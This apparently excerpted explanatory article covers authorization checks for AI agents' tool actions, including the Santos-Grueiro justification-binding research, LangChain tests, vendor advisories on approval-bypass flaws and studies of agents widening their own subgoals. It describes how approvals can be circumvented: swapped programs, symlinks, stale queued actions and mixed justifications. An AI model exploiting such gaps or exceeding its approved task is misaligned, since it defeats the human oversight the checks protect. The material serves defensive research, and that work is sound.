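| Part | What the service checks | Ticket 42 | Pump order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with the right to approve the effect has done so, and the approval still stands | Approval 3 allows the status change | The finance department approves the purchase |
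| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The ticket is still at version 7 | The price is still $120 |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The approval is final | The stock check is finished |
| Exact match | The request is the one that the approval covers | The same ticket, operation and content | 500 pumps of this model for the main plant |
| Eligible path | The task or branch that sent the request may still act | No separate condition | Nobody has cancelled the purchase |

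If someone replaces approval 3, the service refuses the change even though the ticket is still at version 7. If the agent asks to change ticket 99 instead, the service refuses even though nothing has changed since the approval. If approval 3 ends but another approval fully covers the same change, the service applies the change.

### Why two invalid approvals do not make a valid one

All five parts have to belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves 500 pumps at $120 each. The price then rises to $150, and a second manager approves the order at the new price but later withdraws that approval. Neither approval now authorizes the order at $150, because the first still stands but was for $120, and the second has been withdrawn.

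A service that checks each part separately would find a standing approval from the first manager and a current price from the second. Both are genuine, so the order for 500 pumps at $150 would go through, although nobody now approves buying at that price. The difference can be written in one line. Let *J* stand for a justification and *s* for one of its parts. The service should require

∃*J* ∀*s*: part *s* of *J* is valid,

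which means that there is one justification whose parts are all valid. The faulty check requires only

∀*s* ∃*J*: part *s* of *J* is valid,

which means that each part is valid in some justification or other. Santos-Grueiro prevents the mistake by having every claim name the justification to which it belongs. In a test with LangChain, the protected version rejected a mixture of this kind, and applied the change once the experimenters removed the comparison of names. The mixture was the experimenters' own construction, and Santos-Grueiro reports no case of it in a real product.

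He also proved several properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In his model, approvals can end, versions can change and tasks can be cancelled in any order between the service's steps. Every effect still has a complete, valid justification at the moment the service applies it, provided that no change bypasses the service and that each check and its change happen in a single step.

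Much of this follows from how the model defines the service, so the proofs are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. For example, an effect can occur after authority for it has been revoked if the service acts on an earlier verdict, and a mixture of approvals can pass if two justifications share an identifier. The proofs do not show that the working software matches the model.

### What the check stopped

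Santos-Grueiro compared the protected service with a recheck of the resource just before acting. The test used three systems, which handled web pages, tickets and the work of several agents. Each system received four kinds of request that it should have refused. The table shows how many got through.

| What was wrong with the request | Recheck before acting | Protected service |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed before the recheck | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
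| Something changed after the recheck | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Some of the evidence was forged | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A required piece of evidence was missing | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All requests | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Both methods accepted all 12 requests that they should have. Only three of the recheck's nine mistakes came from the gap between checking and acting. The other six occurred because the recheck used less evidence, so a more thorough recheck would presumably have avoided them.

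Another test, which used separate services for approvals and tickets, better isolates the gap between check and action. The client rechecked both before acting, which stopped every change whose approval had ended before the recheck but none whose approval ended after it. The protected version stopped both kinds of change.

The LangChain tests show the gap in a widely used framework. LangChain can pause an agent until a person approves its action. When the person agrees, it carries out the action without rechecking the facts behind the approval. Santos-Grueiro set up 25 runs in which the owner would change something at that point, and 23 got far enough for the change to happen. In those runs, LangChain applied all 28 writes without authority. The added check blocked all 28 of the same writes. The models could not have prevented the unauthorized writes themselves, because none of them had a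 turn between the change and the write.

In a wider set of runs, five models attempted 131 writes. The check applied the 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. It was sometimes stricter than necessary because each approval depended on the version of the whole ticket. A change to a field the agent had not read led to 16 refusals.

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for selecting a justification, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the check compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy. A complete operation across two services took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one on average. These figures do not measure how much time checking adds compared with not checking. Still, even 57 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds a model can spend on one reply. A service that performs all the checks itself is just as safe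 without CommitGate, which mainly helps by refusing bad requests earlier and reporting what is missing.

### Faults in released products

Vendors publish security advisories that describe a fault and its repair. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 from the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the product then did. In five of them, something had changed after the approval:

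- In Cursor, a user could approve an entry in a project's settings that named a program to run. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes how an attacker could then replace the program without triggering another request for approval. Check Point Research explains that Cursor had tied the approval only to the entry's name.
- In OpenClaw, someone could rewrite a script after its approval, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026). The command stayed the same but now did something else.
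- An approved OpenClaw command could run a different program after a change to the setting that tells the computer where to look for programs.
- An approved folder could be a link, and someone could point it to another folder before the command ran. GCVE's *OpenClaw's system.run approval TOCTOU via mutable symlink cwd target on node host* (2026) traces this to a check that compared only the text of the folder's name.
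- OpenClaw could hold an action in a queue and deliver it after the owner had tightened the rules. GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026) reports that it did not compare the action with the new rules.

The queued action is the case most like an outdated instruction, because it was permitted when it was queued and the revision came while it was waiting.

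In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed, but the product did something other than what the person had approved. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes one case in which a space at the end of a program's name could make OpenClaw run a different program from the one it displayed. In others, an approval for one folder or computer also worked for another. Faster messages would not have prevented any of these cases, but checking that the action exactly matched the approval would have.

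The vendors have fixed all 17 faults, usually by checking one more fact when the action runs. The collection does not show how common such faults are. Thirteen of the 17 come from OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro left out four more because their descriptions were open to dispute.

### When another service holds the approval

A service can lock its own records, but the finance department's approval is in the company's system and the order takes effect in the supplier's. Even if the supplier asks whether the approval still stands, the approval might end while the answer is on its way.

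Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*, a permission for one exact effect that works once and soon expires. Just before placing the order, the ordering agent requests a reservation for 500 pumps. The finance department's system checks the approval and issues the reservation, and the supplier's system uses it up in the same step that accepts the order. In the earlier example, the finance department withdrew its approval at 09:30, so its system would have issued no reservation at 09:50. The order would have failed even though the ordering agent did not read about the withdrawal until 09:55.

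Like a lease, however, a reservation remains valid if the approval ends after its issue. Write τ for the time it lasts and ε for the largest error of either system's clock. The supplier can use the reservation no later than

τ + 2ε

after its issue. Suppose it lasts 10 seconds and each clock can be wrong by one second. If the finance department's clock is a second fast, the expiry time is a second too late. If the supplier's clock is a second slow, the supplier accepts the reservation for another second after that. A reservation issued at 09:50:00 could then work until 09:50:12. If the finance department withdrew its approval at 09:50:01, the pumps could still be ordered up to 11 seconds later.

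The delay is therefore limited but not eliminated. To eliminate it, the finance department would need a way to cancel reservations, but a cancellation also takes time to arrive. Alternatively, the two systems would have to complete the order together, but then the order could not go through while either system was unreachable.

A shorter reservation reduces the risk but may expire before anyone can use it. In one test, 16 programs each sent a request to change a different ticket at the same time. When reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, about 96% of the requests succeeded, and at 300 milliseconds nearly all did. When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted. The first change gave the ticket a new version, which made the other 15 reservations useless. All these tests ran on one computer or on two in the same data centre, so a company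 and a distant supplier would probably need longer reservations.

### What the check cannot see

The service can check only the facts that its policy declares. If the policy for the pump order does not mention the price, the service will accept an order at twice the price. Declaring too much can make the service refuse harmless requests. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to a counter that rose with every change on a service, the service refused all nine harmless requests in the test. It accepted all nine when the approvals depended only on facts relevant to each request.

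In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested a similar check on 4,403 requests that had become invalid after the agent received permission, and found that its effectiveness depended heavily on which facts the policy included. An earlier check let all of them through. Checking only for an exact match at the last moment let through 61%, and checking only the authority let through 39%. The full check let none through and accepted all 5,899 valid requests.

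Shu then tried the full check on 2,560 attacks that other researchers designed, and 25% of them produced an invalid effect. These attacks relied on facts that Shu's check did not represent, such as where a piece of data came from. A system called CONTINUITY stopped every attack, but the attacks came from its own test suite. Shu also tested a version of Santos-Grueiro's approach, which let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and a different receiving service.

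Like SoundGate, the check cannot stop an effect that bypasses it. If the ordering agent has a password for the supplier's website, it can order there without a reservation unless the supplier requires one. The company could keep the password in its own purchasing system and have that system place all orders. But the check would then happen before the order left the company, so a withdrawal could still come while the order was on its way to the supplier.

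### A changed wish under a valid permission

Even a complete check can pass an order that the company no longer wants. Suppose the finance department allows the ordering agent to buy up to 500 pumps. At 09:30 the company cuts the number it wants to 200 but doesn't change the permission. When the agent orders 500 at 09:50, the approval still stands, the price is the same, the stock check is finished, the order is within the limit and nobody has cancelled the purchase. The service accepts the order, and the company gets 300 more pumps than it wants.

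Whether the service refuses depends on what the company recorded at 09:30:

| What the company records | Order for 500 at 09:50 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the limit of 500 stands | Accepted | The company gets 300 unwanted pumps |
| "Number wanted: 200", as a fact that every order must match | Refused | Someone has to keep the number up to date |
| An approval for exactly 200 in place of the old limit | Refused | Every change of number needs a new approval |
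| A new version of the whole request | Refused | A new delivery note would also block the order |

Recording the number as a separate fact seems best for the pumps, because it blocks the outdated order without making the finance department approve every change. The service's policy must also declare that number as a premise, or the service will never compare it with the order.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a record that could hold such a number. It is a structured contract for the task that sets out the result the principal wants, the limits, and the steps the agent may take. A service checks each effect against the contract at the moment it occurs. If a relevant rule or fact changes, the agent has to stop until it is authorised again. If the contract itself changes, a new run begins.

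The system prevented every forbidden outcome in 48 tests in which an agent's plan strayed from its task, and it completed all 48 matching harmless tasks. The tests covered agents that widened their own task, but not principals who changed their minds.

Under this design, ordinary text gives an agent no authority. If the company writes "make it 200" in a chat, someone has to enter the number in the contract, and the company or a service it trusts has to approve the entry. If the purchasing agent does this when it reads the message at 09:40, the order for 500 fails at 09:50. If it only forwards the message to the ordering agent, the number in the contract is still 500 at 09:50 and the order goes through.
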